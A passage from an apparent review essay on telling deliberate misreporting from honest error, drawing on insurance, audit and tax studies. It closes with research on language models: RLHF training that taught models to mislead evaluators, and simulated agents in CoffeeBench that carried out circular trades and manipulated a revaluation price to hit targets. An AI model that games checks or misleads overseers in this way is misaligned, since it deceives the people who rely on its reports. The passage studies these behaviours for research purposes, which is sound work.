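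*Management of the loss reserve accrual and the distribution of earnings* (Beaver, McNichols and Nelson, 2003) found two patterns that are hard to explain as honest errors. First, insurers reporting small profits had understated their reserves relative to those reporting small losses. Honest errors should hardly differ between insurers on either side of zero. Second, insurers with the highest profits had made the largest income-decreasing adjustments to their reserves. Honest errors would produce the opposite, because an insurer that accidentally sets its reserves too low is more likely to report one of the highest profits. The results fit managers turning small losses into reported profits and saving some profit in very good years, though highly profitable insurers may also have wanted to postpone tax.

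*Loss Reserve Errors, Income Smoothing and Firm Risk* (2014) avoids the ex-post problem by comparing reserve errors with insurers' investments, since a mistake about car accidents does not change the return on a bond. Using US data from 1991 to 2012, it found larger errors at insurers with riskier investments. Managers may have used reserves to offset swings in investment income. But the result concerns the size of the errors, so it could also arise because some insurers take more risks in all parts of their business, even though the analysis controlled for risk in the insurance business.

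Another test checks whether one revision to an estimate predicts the next. If the car insurer used everything it knew when it raised its estimate in 2021, that increase should not help predict the next revision. Beaver and McNichols (1998), in *The Characteristics and Valuation of Loss Reserves of Property Casualty Insurers*, found that revisions did predict later revisions. An insurer that keeps raising the same estimate by 3 million a year is probably not using information it already has.

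Managers might release bad news slowly to protect their profits, but some honest forecasting methods also adjust slowly, for instance by averaging this year's claims with those from earlier years. Beaver and McNichols's test can therefore show that reserves left out available information, but not why. They also found that investors partly allowed for the missing information when pricing shares, much as investors do in Fischer and Verrecchia's model.

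### Several owners of one bond

Even similar insurers have different customers, so some of the difference between their reserve errors may not come from manipulation. This is much less of a problem when several insurers own the same bond, because the bond should be worth about the same to all of them on a given day. A researcher can then compare the values they report.

*Strategic estimation of asset fair values* (Hanley, Jagolinzer and Nikolova, 2018) measured how far each insurer's valuation of a security was above the consensus of all the insurers that held it. US rules sort valuations into three levels. Level 1 uses market prices for identical assets, Level 2 uses other observable information, such as prices of similar assets, and Level 3 relies on information that outsiders can't observe.

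Insurers reported higher values when they made the estimate themselves, regardless of the level they reported. Values were also more inflated when an insurer claimed to need Level 3 information for a security that other holders generally valued at Level 2. Insurers with stronger reasons to look financially healthy were more likely to make their own estimates, and their portfolios were more inflated as a result. Some listed insurers that inflated their own estimates reported them as Level 2, which may have made the inflation harder to notice.

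The difficulty of valuing the security can't explain these gaps by itself, because the other insurers had to value the same one. An insurer that disagrees with the consensus may be right because it knows more than the others. But better knowledge should sometimes lead to a lower value, and there is no clear reason why insurers that benefit from higher values should have it more often. Insurers also had limited opportunity to inflate values. Koo notes that, in Hanley and colleagues' data, they estimated only about 5.6% of their fixed-income values themselves and took the rest from third parties.

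Sen and Sharma (2020), in *Internal Models, Make Believe Prices, and Bond Market Cornering*, found a sharper contrast in incentives. US life insurers generally report bonds to their regulators at roughly the price they paid, but they must write a bond down if it appears to have permanently lost value. A write-down is more likely once the bond's market value falls below that price. Suppose two insurers own the same bond, now worth about 80. One paid 100 and the other paid 80. The insurer that paid 100 has a reason to report a value close to 100, while the one that paid 80 has little to gain by reporting more than 80.

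During the 2008 financial crisis, insurers that had paid more for a bond reported higher values for it, but only when they used their own models rather than market prices or outside quotes. This pattern was strongest at insurers short of regulatory capital.

An insurer that paid more for a bond might honestly value it more highly, either because it clings to the price it paid or because it was more optimistic about the bond from the start. However, outside the crisis, when insurers had less to gain from high values, Sen and Sharma found no relationship between the price paid and the reported value. Honest stubbornness may matter only when prices collapse, but this would not easily explain why insurers short of capital were more stubborn than the rest.

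Bond investors often measure value by the credit spread, the extra yield a bond pays over a safe one. A lower spread means a higher price. In 2008, spreads on bonds that insurers valued with their own models were about 2.2 percentage points lower than on similar bonds with outside prices. With that gap, a hypothetical ten-year bond paying 6% interest and worth about 85 on the market would be reported at 100. Sen and Sharma estimate that accurate values would have reduced life insurers' regulatory capital by a further $9 billion to $18 billion.

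They also found more misreporting where regulators had less to compare a value with. The gap in spreads reached 3.9 percentage points for privately placed bonds, and misreporting was greater for bonds that few insurers owned. States with more supervisory staff and larger budgets had less misreporting, but only for bonds with several owners. A larger staff may not help much when only one insurer owns a bond and nobody else values it.

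Insurers also seem to have chosen assets with this in mind. After a rule change made it easier to use internal models, the insurers that had relied on them most in 2008 increased their holdings of opaque bonds and bonds with few owners, relative to those that had relied on them least. If so, managers can create a hard-to-audit account by buying assets that are difficult to check, and we can't assume that the difficulty of auditing a company's accounts was fixed before its managers had any incentive to misstate them.

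Valuations of the same asset can also differ for reasons that are hard to connect to any one incentive. *Is Beauty in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Berfeld, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compared the values companies gave their own debt with the values investors gave the same securities. The companies' values tended to fall at both extremes of the range. If the companies had simply wanted to make their debt look smaller, their values would have fallen mostly at the low end.

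### The company that had its own estimate

The SEC's case against the delivery company UPS contains more direct evidence of what people inside a company knew. The SEC's *Extension Order* (2025) recounts that UPS's corporate strategy group analysed the company's trucking business, UPS Freight, in 2019. The group concluded that the business would probably sell for only $350 million to $650 million, and that nearly $500 million of goodwill had lost its value.

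For the official goodwill test, UPS used an outside consultant's valuation of about $2 billion and wrote off nothing. The SEC found that UPS had not given the consultant the information needed to value the business fairly. The agency also said, in a press release quoted in a Columbia Business School article, that UPS had approved assumptions no prospective buyer would have made.

In October 2020, UPS signed a non-binding outline agreement to sell Freight for $800 million, subject to adjustments that were likely to lower the price. It still relied on a $2 billion valuation for that year's goodwill test and didn't tell the consultant about the proposed sale. UPS said in a quarterly report that no events or changes in circumstances indicated that the goodwill might have lost value. It wrote off the goodwill in the last quarter of 2020, after agreeing to sell the business for about $650 million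 net. The write-off reduced its net income for the year by about 20%.

An outsider who saw only the $2 billion figure could have attributed the difference to an optimistic but honest forecast. The internal estimate makes that much less plausible, because the rules required UPS to use the price it would get from a sale, and its own staff had estimated that price. The two valuations differed by at least $1.35 billion. The eventual price was at the top of the staff's range, which supports their estimate over the consultant's.

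A screen for depressed share prices would have been unlikely to find the UPS case. In the Columbia article, the accounting professor Shivaram Rajgopal describes a search for companies with over $1 billion of goodwill and other intangible assets and a market value below book value. It found 507 companies worldwide, some of which may have had good reasons not to make a write-off. The search could not catch a company like UPS, whose market value was almost seven times its book value in 2024. A large, profitable company can hide a failed acquisition without any sign of a problem in its share price.

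UPS paid a $45 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UPS to Pay $45 Million SEC Penalty Over Improper Valuation* (2024). The SEC's *Order Approving Plan of Distribution* (2026) approved a plan for distributing the money.

The internal estimate shows what people in the company knew, but not necessarily what the people responsible for the accounts intended. The anti-fraud provisions that the SEC found UPS had violated were the two parts of section 17(a) that do not require proof of intent to deceive.

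## What checking removes and what it displaces

UPS's internal estimate became public because the SEC investigated the company. Researchers rarely see such documents, but they can sometimes measure selective correction directly by comparing a company's figures before and after its auditor corrected them. They can also study what happens when checks become stricter, since a manager determined to report a certain profit may move a misstatement elsewhere rather than drop it.

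### Before and after the audit

In *Earnings Management and Audit Adjustments*, Amat, Elvira and Platikanova collected published corrections to the accounts of 42 large Spanish companies, all past or current members of the IBEX 35 share index. Audit firms had required most of the corrections, and the central bank had required those at financial companies. In 336 annual reports from 1997 to 2004, they found 75 misstatements, of which 63 overstated profit and 12 understated it.

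Many of the corrections were large. In 2001, 40% of the companies had a correction, and the average correction was worth 71% of net earnings. In 2003, the average was 9%.

If companies had made honest errors equally often in both directions, auditors would have had to correct about five times as large a share of overstatements as of understatements, for example 80% against 15%, to end up with 63 corrections of overstatements and 12 of understatements. Auditors do seem more likely to correct overstatements, as Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley's survey showed. But a fivefold difference is a lot to attribute to auditors alone, so the drafts probably contained more overstatements too. The evidence is somewhat weaker than 75 independent cases would be, because some companies needed corrections two or three years running.

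Amat and colleagues call every company with a correction an earnings manipulator, though they have no separate evidence of motive. These companies had more debt than the others (80% of assets against 63%) and lower sales (26% of assets against 52%). Companies under pressure could fit this profile, but so do banks, which borrow most of their money and have small revenues relative to their assets. The profile may therefore partly reflect how often the central bank required corrections.

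Counts like these also miss much of what auditing does. As Amat and colleagues point out, companies know they will be audited and may prepare their accounts more carefully. They may ask the auditor about a difficult transaction before recording it, or fix an error before the year ends. So even a draft differs from what managers would have reported if they had expected no audit.

Using Chinese data, Lennox, Wu and Zhang found in *The effect of audit adjustments on earnings quality* that auditors' corrections made profits smoother and more persistent and improved the quality of accruals. The corrections also lowered accruals more than they reduced the accruals' distance from zero.

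That last result matters for studies that judge auditors by the absolute size of their clients' discretionary accruals. Suppose one auditor cuts a client's accruals from +3% of assets to +1%, and another cuts a different client's from −1% to −3%. Average accruals have fallen by 2 percentage points, but their average absolute size is still 2%, so a researcher who ignored the sign would conclude that the auditors had no effect.

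The corrections did not reduce the jump in the number of companies at zero profit. This is a little surprising, because SEC staff have said that even a small error can matter if it turns a loss into a profit. Auditors in China may have let such errors pass as immaterial, or companies may have crossed zero through genuine transactions, which would leave nothing to correct. The researchers caution that their findings may not apply outside China.

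In *Earnings management, audit adjustments, and the financing of corporate acquisitions*, Lennox, Wang and Wu compare companies that have different incentives to raise their share price. A company that buys another with its own shares gains from a high share price because it hands over fewer shares. To pay 100 million, it needs 10 million shares at a price of 10, but only about 9.1 million at a price of 11. A company that pays cash has less to gain from a high share price.

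The researchers compared the two groups before and after their acquisitions. Auditors made larger downward corrections just before acquisitions paid for in shares. This is what we would expect if managers had inflated their drafts to get a better deal.

The auditors may also have looked harder because they knew that a share-financed deal could end in a dispute. Regulators' later sanctions suggested that the corrections were justified, so the auditors were probably not just being overcautious. But an auditor who looks harder will find more genuine overstatements even if the drafts are no worse than usual. To rule this out, a researcher would need to know how much work the auditors did in each case.

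### Large and small audit firms

Most researchers can't see draft accounts, so they compare companies whose auditors differ. In 1998, Connie Becker and three co-authors applied the Jones model to about 12,600 company-years in the United States. They found that discretionary accruals were higher at clients of smaller audit firms than at clients of the six largest, by 1.5% to 2.1% of assets. That gap is roughly 40% to 50% of the average company's profit. If auditing caused the gap, large audit firms would be preventing a great deal of manipulation.

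But companies choose their auditors. One that plans to stretch its accounts may avoid a strict firm, and a large firm can turn away clients that look risky. In an invented example, the small firm does more to clean up the accounts and still ends up with the worse ones:

| Overstatement, % of assets | Client of large firm | Client of small firm |
|---|---|---|
| In the draft | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Removed by the auditor | 0.2 | 1.0 |
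| In the published accounts | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Something like this may happen in China. Chen, Krishnan and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Big 4 Auditors Enhance Audit Quality?* that the four largest audit firms were less likely than others to make corrections that lowered profit. Smaller firms' corrections improved the quality of earnings, while the results for the largest firms were mixed. The largest firms' clients had higher-quality earnings before the audit, which explained a significant part of those firms' apparent advantage.

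Large audit firms could still deserve some credit for those better drafts. A finance director who expects a strict auditor may not bother to submit an inflated figure. Pre-audit data can show that a difference existed before the auditor made corrections, but not whether it came from the company's choice of auditor or from fear of that auditor.

Changes in the rules can get around the problem of choice, though stricter rules don't always produce more correction. China began requiring auditors to examine companies' internal controls and publicly disclose any weaknesses. Lennox and Wu (2022), in *Mandatory Internal Control Audits, Audit Adjustments, and Financial Reporting Quality*, argue that this worsened conflicts between auditors and clients and made auditors less likely to detect and correct misstatements, and they report evidence consistent with that argument. A client might resist a correction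 because it suggests that the company's own controls missed something. In Ewert and Wagenhofer's model of enforcement, auditors might also do less under a stricter regime, though for a different reason.

A fall in corrections after a rule change is hard to interpret without other evidence, because managers may have submitted drafts with fewer misstatements or auditors may have stopped pressing for corrections.

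### From accruals to business decisions

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made accounting manipulation riskier for American managers. It required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts personally, and it put auditors under the PCAOB's supervision. Managers who still wanted to report a higher profit had a reason to change how they ran the business instead.

For example, suppose a furniture manufacturer spends 1,000,000 a year on factory rent and machinery, and makes and sells 10,000 desks. The whole 1,000,000 counts against this year's profit, or 100 per desk. If it makes 12,500 desks and still sells 10,000, the factory cost per desk falls to 80. The manufacturer then records 200,000 of the factory cost as inventory, for the 2,500 unsold desks, instead of counting it against this year's profit, so profit rises by 200,000. It has spent money on wood and wages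 for desks that nobody has ordered, but it may not have broken any accounting rule.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, looked for signs of decisions like this. They used models of normal business to identify companies with unusually high production costs, unusually low spending on items such as advertising and research, or unusually low cash flow for their sales. The study found that accrual-based earnings management rose steadily from 1987 until the Act and then fell significantly, while real earnings management declined before the Act and increased afterward.

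A fall in accruals alone could mean that managers had less to gain from inflating profit or that they had more to fear. In the minimal model, halving k has the same effect on bias as doubling c. But a weaker motive should also reduce real manipulation, so the rise in real manipulation favours the explanation that accounting manipulation had become riskier. The rise doesn't show whether managers simply switched methods or responded to investors' greater trust in reported profit, as in Ewert and Wagenhofer's 2005 model.

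Managers' motives were changing too. Cohen and colleagues found that equity-based pay rose alongside accrual management before the Act. Managers with more unexercised stock options reported more income-increasing accruals, while those receiving more new options reported fewer. Both findings fit the managers' financial interests. An option lets its holder buy shares at a fixed price, so existing options gain value when the share price rises. Companies usually set that fixed price at the share price on the day they grant the option, so a manager about to receive one benefits if the share price is low that day.

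Other events also make the period difficult to study. The dotcom boom had ended, and Enron, its auditor Arthur Andersen, and WorldCom had collapsed. Managers and auditors might have become more cautious even without a new law. The United States had also had a recession in 2001. A company that is short of money may cut its advertising for that reason alone, and one that misjudges demand may end up with unsold goods. Both would look like real earnings management. Because the Act covered nearly all companies listed in the United States at once, researchers have no similar group of unaffected American companies to compare them with.

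Amy Zang's 2012 study depends less on this one event. Zang examined about 6,500 company-years between 1987 and 2008 in which companies had only just reached a profit target. Accrual manipulation is riskier for a company that has a strict auditor or has used up much of its accounting flexibility. Real manipulation costs more for a company that is financially weak or struggling against competitors. Zang found that managers used more of one method when the other was riskier or more costly.

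A manager can cut advertising or build extra desks only before the year ends, but can adjust many accruals afterward, when the year's results are nearly known. If real decisions have raised profit more than expected, the manager needs less help from accruals. Consistent with this, Zang found that companies with unexpectedly high real manipulation had lower discretionary accruals.

There is no obvious reason for honest errors in accruals to shrink after a manager has cut too much advertising. However, both of Zang's measures are residuals from models of normal business, so a flaw that the models share could create a link between them. Zang's results support the idea that managers substitute one method for the other, but a researcher can't use them to tell whether a particular company did so.

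### Random audits in Denmark

Regulators seldom audit companies at random, but tax authorities sometimes audit individuals this way. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and deliberately did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

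Danish employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the tax authority. For other income, such as earnings from self-employment, the authority often has only the taxpayer's word. Auditors found that people had failed to declare about 0.3% of the income that third parties reported, compared with roughly 40% of the income that no third party reported. Third parties reported most income, so the overall rate of evasion was only about 2%.

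Honest mistakes would also produce a contrast in this direction. The Danish tax authority fills in much of the return using third parties' figures, so a wage earner has little to get wrong. A self-employed carpenter has to keep records and work out which expenses are deductible.

The letters provide better evidence because the authority assigned them at random. They raised self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties. A letter doesn't make a carpenter's income easier to calculate. It might make an honest carpenter more careful, but that should turn up forgotten expenses as well as forgotten income, so there is no obvious reason for reported income to rise on average.

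People the authority had audited the year before also reported more of this income. That result is more ambiguous than the effect of the letters, because an audit can teach an honest person what the rules require.

Kleven and colleagues also studied points in the Danish tax schedule where the tax rate jumps. Higher rates led people to hide more of their self-reported income, as the minimal model predicts for hard-to-check accounts, but the effect was small. The chance of getting caught seems to have mattered much more than the amount of tax at stake.

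### Costs that followed revenue in Ecuador

The Danish letters warned of an audit in general, but Ecuador's tax authority put pressure on a single line of the tax return, so we can see what companies did with the others. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied almost 8,000 notices that the authority sent in 2011 and 2012 to companies that had declared less revenue than third parties, such as their customers, had reported. The notices concerned returns already filed for past years. Companies could change what they reported but not the business they had done in those years, so real earnings management can't explain the results.

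Only 11% to 19% of companies amended their returns, depending on the round of notices. Those that raised their reported revenue did so by 93 cents for each dollar of their gap with the third-party figure, when the notice stated that figure. They also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue.

One notice that Carrillo and colleagues reproduce compares declared revenue of $190,500 with a third-party figure of $255,300. Suppose that company had originally declared costs of $180,000:

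| | Original return | Typical amendment | Revenue corrected, costs unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $190,500 | $250,800 | $255,300 |
| Costs | $180,000 | $237,900 | $180,000 |
| Profit | $10,500 | $12,900 | $75,300 |

Companies in Ecuador had to give 15% of their profit to employees and pay 25% tax on the rest. At those rates, the typical amendment would add about $500 to this company's tax bill, compared with almost $14,000 if it had corrected only its revenue. The notices raised about $2 million in all. If every company in the last two rounds had matched the stated revenue and changed nothing else, those rounds alone would have raised $193 million.

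The 96 cents is less damning than it looks, because an honest correction could produce nearly the same number. A company that had forgotten to include one of its branches would need to add the branch's costs as well as its sales. The companies that amended their returns had originally reported average costs of about 95 cents per dollar of revenue, so a forgotten branch with ordinary profit margins would add close to 96 cents of costs for each dollar of sales.

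Carrillo and colleagues have better evidence against honest mistakes. Of the companies that received notices, 28% had originally declared no revenue, and it is hard to forget a whole year's sales. More than half of the gaps exceeded $50,000. If companies had forgotten part of their business, those with high margins on the original return should also tend to have high margins on the part they added, but the correlation was −0.01. Companies also tended to add costs that the authority would find hard to verify, and the line they changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs".

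In the first round of notices, the authority told companies that their reported revenue was too low but not by how much. Those that raised it closed only 36 cents of each dollar of the gap between their figure and the authority's, and 6% of amending companies matched the authority's figure exactly. When later notices included the figure, 36% matched it.

A company's true revenue doesn't depend on what the tax authority tells it. An honest company that rechecked its books should usually have found at least as much revenue as third parties had reported, because those reports left out most cash sales to consumers. Companies seem instead to have guessed how much the authority knew. The authority didn't assign the wording at random and selected companies somewhat differently in the first round, so part of the gap between 36 and 93 cents could have other causes. But only a large difference between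 the groups could explain all of it.

Some of the added costs may still have been real. In the wider population of companies, 26% of returns showed lower costs than third parties had reported. Carrillo and colleagues explain that the authority is more suspicious of companies with low profits relative to revenue. A company that hides sales may therefore hide real costs too, and declare them only when a notice forces it to declare the sales. Its first return would then be deliberately false, but the costs it added later would be real. The researchers nonetheless conclude that at least some of the added costs were probably fake.

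### When honest reporters shift too

Errors that move from one account to another are harder to explain without a response to incentives than errors that stay concentrated in the same accounts. When a tax authority starts checking revenue, administrative costs do not become any harder to calculate or check. If companies then start to overstate those costs, something must connect the two lines, and a desired level of profit is an obvious candidate.

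Honest behaviour can also connect them, as in the case of the forgotten branch. Similarly, a finance team that has to document every invoice for a stricter auditor has less time for its bad-debt estimate. The estimate becomes less accurate, but not consistently too high or too low.

The auditor may also be short of time. Suppose an audit firm moves 100 hours from checking the allowance to checking the invoices. It will miss more errors in the allowance, and the published accounts will look as though the company had moved its misstatements there. A researcher with the company's draft accounts could tell the difference, because an honest company's draft allowance would be no less accurate than before.

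Ecuador's notices happened to create what may be the most useful comparison, because they changed only the reporter's knowledge of the check and left the facts the same. Once the reporter has looked at the books, knowing about the check should change an honest report very little.

Even a clear response of this kind would not prove a conscious plan to deceive. An accountant whose auditor queries every doubtful invoice but never the allowance may gradually become more generous with the allowance without thinking of it as a strategy. Training could conceivably shift an AI system's errors in a similar way. A lack of displacement does not show that a reporter is honest, either. In Ecuador, third parties had reported more revenue for each company that received a notice than the company itself had declared, yet more than 80% of these companies filed no amendment and so displaced nothing.

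## Evidence from language models

People who test language models can train the same model under different incentives and can often look up the right answer, two things accounting researchers can rarely do. Few model testers have used these advantages to study where a model's errors end up, and other researchers dispute the best-known experiment.

### Wrong answers that people accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge answers a model gave before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and wrote an argument for its choice. Evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it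 on tests they wrote themselves.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One used a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model fitted to users' preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

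| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Evaluators approved of the model's answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct.

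Wen and colleagues calculated the rates in the table only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Otherwise, training might have raised the rates just by fixing the obvious mistakes and leaving the subtle ones. Because the questions are the same, the increase must come from a change in the wrong answers.

After training, the model's arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. Before, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set of tests for the problem. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set.

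To compare incentives, the researchers also trained models with rewards based on the correct answers, and false acceptance rose much less in these models. The comparison isolates the incentive better in programming, where the two rewards differed only in which tests a program had to pass. In reading, the correct-answer reward depended only on the model's choice of answer, not its argument. The arguments stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The reading comparison therefore changes both whether the reward tracks the truth and whether it encourages the model to argue well.

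Wen and colleagues also looked for signs inside the model that a program was wrong. They adapted a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. The model may have had no internal record that its program was wrong, or the method may have failed to find one. Either way, the experiment provides nothing comparable to the internal estimate in the UPS case.

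### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) that bugs in the training code may have caused much of the effect. They agree that training on human feedback can in principle reward a model for misleading people, but they object that this experiment provides little evidence of how often that happens in normal training.

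In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could not tell whether the argument was true. The training code also cut each story to 482 tokens (words or parts of words), although the average story had about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to settle the question, and it found that about 88% of the time they did not.

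So the model usually could not determine the right answer during training, and the reward model could not have identified it. The model could learn little except how to make a guess sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question.

They then reran one of the three settings (reading with the general reward model) and gave both models the full story, which required a newer language model that could handle longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered instead of afterward. Its accuracy rose from about 49% to about 72% as the reward rose, whereas in the original setup accuracy had slipped as the reward rose.

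This is a serious problem for the reading results, but the rerun has limits too. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human evaluators, so they did not measure false acceptance. They looked for rising reward with falling accuracy, so they would not have counted a model that kept guessing while its arguments improved, even though it would mislead more people.

The use of full stories also cannot be the only reason the effect disappeared. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new instructions but hid the stories from the reward model and shortened them again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. The choice of model or the order of reasoning and answer must therefore have mattered too, which suggests that the original result was fragile.

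Wen and colleagues replied that they had built flaws into the reward on purpose. They wanted to imitate a real judge with little time, who cannot check a long article either. They had not told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. They added that shortening texts is common in popular training software, although the leading AI companies may have the resources to avoid it. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentioned neither the shortened stories nor the missing ones.

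Part of this argument is about whether the developers "intended" the misleading behaviour, which is irrelevant to whether training optimized for it. It matters more which claims could be verified when the reward was assigned. In the reading task none could, so the rater was like an auditor who reads the finance director's memo but never opens the ledger. The experiment can show at most that training makes arguments more persuasive when the rater can't verify any claims. It can't show what happens when a rater can verify some claims but not others, which is the usual situation in an audit.

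The programming task comes closer to that situation, because its reward checked the easy cases and ignored the hard ones. Chandna and colleagues also found flaws in this task. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. But they did not rerun this task, and said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. For now, the programming result is the better evidence of optimized misleading, though it comes from ten evaluators and one small model.

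A rater's error rate may matter less than whether a model can learn to exploit the errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with imperfect automatic checkers, concludes that random mistakes mostly slow learning down. But training can stall or collapse if a checker wrongly accepts a kind of answer that the model can find and reproduce. The review describes the evidence as strong in a narrow set of settings and thin elsewhere.

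### Subtler errors with no rater to fool

Errors can become harder to notice even when training rewards only correct answers. Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*. Most people will notice if a model describes a cloudy sky as clear, but many won't notice if it wrongly describes a boat as wooden when the picture doesn't clearly show the material. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026), called these errors "obvious" and "elusive", respectively.

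Five volunteers checked each item, with 20 seconds to decide whether a statement matched the image. An item counted as obvious if at least four judged it correctly. It counted as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but the typical response took longer than 12 seconds.

Pang and colleagues then trained three models by comparing their answers with reference answers. The last two columns below are calculated from the models' error rates, assuming that a test contains equal numbers of obvious and elusive items. For LLaVA-OneVision, the elusive share before training is 67.3 / (46.6 + 67.3) = 59%.

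| Model | Error rate on obvious items | Error rate on elusive items | Elusive share of errors before | Elusive share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 46.6% → 19.4% | 67.3% → 43.2% | 59% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.0% → 17.4% | 62.1% → 41.1% | 65% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 49.6% → 23.4% | 72.1% → 55.5% | 59% | 70% |

The full dataset has 1,114 obvious items and 715 elusive ones. With that mix, the elusive share for LLaVA-OneVision would rise from 48% to 59%, which is about the same increase.

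The model made fewer elusive errors after training than before, but its obvious errors fell by a larger proportion. An investigator who saw only the last two columns might therefore wrongly suspect that it had learned to hide its mistakes. Its answers were also graded against an answer key, so there was no rater to fool with a convincing wrong answer.

Selective correction can therefore produce this pattern without any reward for misleading people. The process differs slightly from an audit because the answer key flagged every error and the model was slower to unlearn the subtle ones. Details that people find hard to make out in an image may also be hard for the model, so this difficulty probably explains much of the pattern.

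Pang and colleagues also tested whether people could spot the errors in LLaVA-OneVision's descriptions of images. Ten participants judged 100 incorrect descriptions that the model wrote before training and 100 that it wrote afterward. They detected 70% of the errors in the first set and 60% in the second.

The shift towards elusive errors would explain only part of that drop. Suppose people catch 90% of obvious errors and 35% of elusive ones. If 10% of all errors shift from obvious to elusive, detection falls by 5.5 percentage points, about half the drop Pang and colleagues found. Training may also have made individual errors harder to notice, or the rest of the drop could be chance. With 100 descriptions per version, a 10-point gap would arise by chance about 14% of the time if the participants all agreed about each description, and less often if they disagreed.

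A third version of the model is another reason for caution. Pang and colleagues added a penalty for wrong answers that was larger when people found the answers harder to check. The extra penalty was four times as large for a question that only 20% of people judged correctly as for one that 80% judged correctly. This version had an error rate of 18.0% on obvious items and 34.9% on elusive ones, and people detected 77.2% of the errors in its descriptions.

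The penalty seems to have worked, since this model made fewer elusive errors and people caught more of its errors overall. But under the equal-numbers assumption, about 66% of its errors were still elusive, compared with 59% for the untrained model. If the elusive share determined how many errors people noticed, they should have caught fewer than 70%. Either the test items are a poor guide to the errors in free descriptions, or ten participants are too few to measure these differences reliably.

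### Circular trades in a simulated coffee market

In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the AI company Sakana AI and the audit firm KPMG AZSA simulated a coffee market with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. A language model agent (a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands) ran each firm. The agents could message one another and trade at any price they agreed on.

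The researchers saw no misconduct when they told the agents only to maximize net income. None of the agents they were evaluating traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message. The researchers then gave both roasters a target for 30 simulated days that was higher than any model had reached without one. Each agent could choose how to reach the target, but would lose its job if it missed. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, always ran one roaster, while the model running the other varied.

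Two GPT-6 Astra agents with a revenue target of $20,000 sold each other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 per kg, about 60 times the market price. Each recorded $30,000 of revenue, and neither payment was due for 90 days. Auditors call this a circular trade.

A net-income target of $8,000 required a different scheme. Each roaster sold the other 1 kg of unroasted coffee for $12,000. The coffee had cost about $7, so each recorded a profit of nearly $12,000. Each also recorded the coffee it bought as $12,000 of inventory, which would become an expense only when it sold or used the coffee. One roaster turned away orders from retailers because filling them would have used up the kilogram it had bought.

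In some runs, the simulator ended the period by writing down any coffee in inventory that had cost more than its recent market price. This removed most of the gain from these trades.

| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Net-income target, no revaluation | Net-income target, with revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
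| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Across the four pairings, revaluation reduced the number of runs with inflated trades from 6 of 12 to 1 of 12. Claude Sonnet 5.5 never took part, though it had the same target. In one reply, it refused, saying the revenue would have no economic substance.

But the two GPT-6 Astra agents then turned to the market price that the revaluation depended on. The simulator took the price of roasted coffee from the past 14 days of sales to retailers, or used a fixed ceiling if there had been no sales. The agents stopped selling specialty coffee to retailers before the end of the run, presumably so that the ceiling would apply. They then sold their specialty stock to each other at the highest price the revaluation would accept. Each sale produced a profit, and the simulator did not write down the value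 of the stock.

This resembles the case of Insignia Solutions, where sales managers falsified the stock reports used to make an estimate. It also means the fall from 6 runs to 1 may overstate how well revaluation worked. Sugiura and colleagues counted a trade as inflated only if its price was more than 1.5 times the most a consumer would pay, and they acknowledge that this misses schemes with prices closer to the market's.

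The agents explained their reasons openly in messages to their rivals. One wrote, "My board evaluates revenue only, with a $20,000 target." Another described its plan as a "transparent reciprocal purchase" and set out the accounting rule that made it profitable. An investigator with these messages would have little trouble establishing what the trades were for. However, the runs included no auditor, so they don't show whether the agents would have been as open with one as they were with potential partners.

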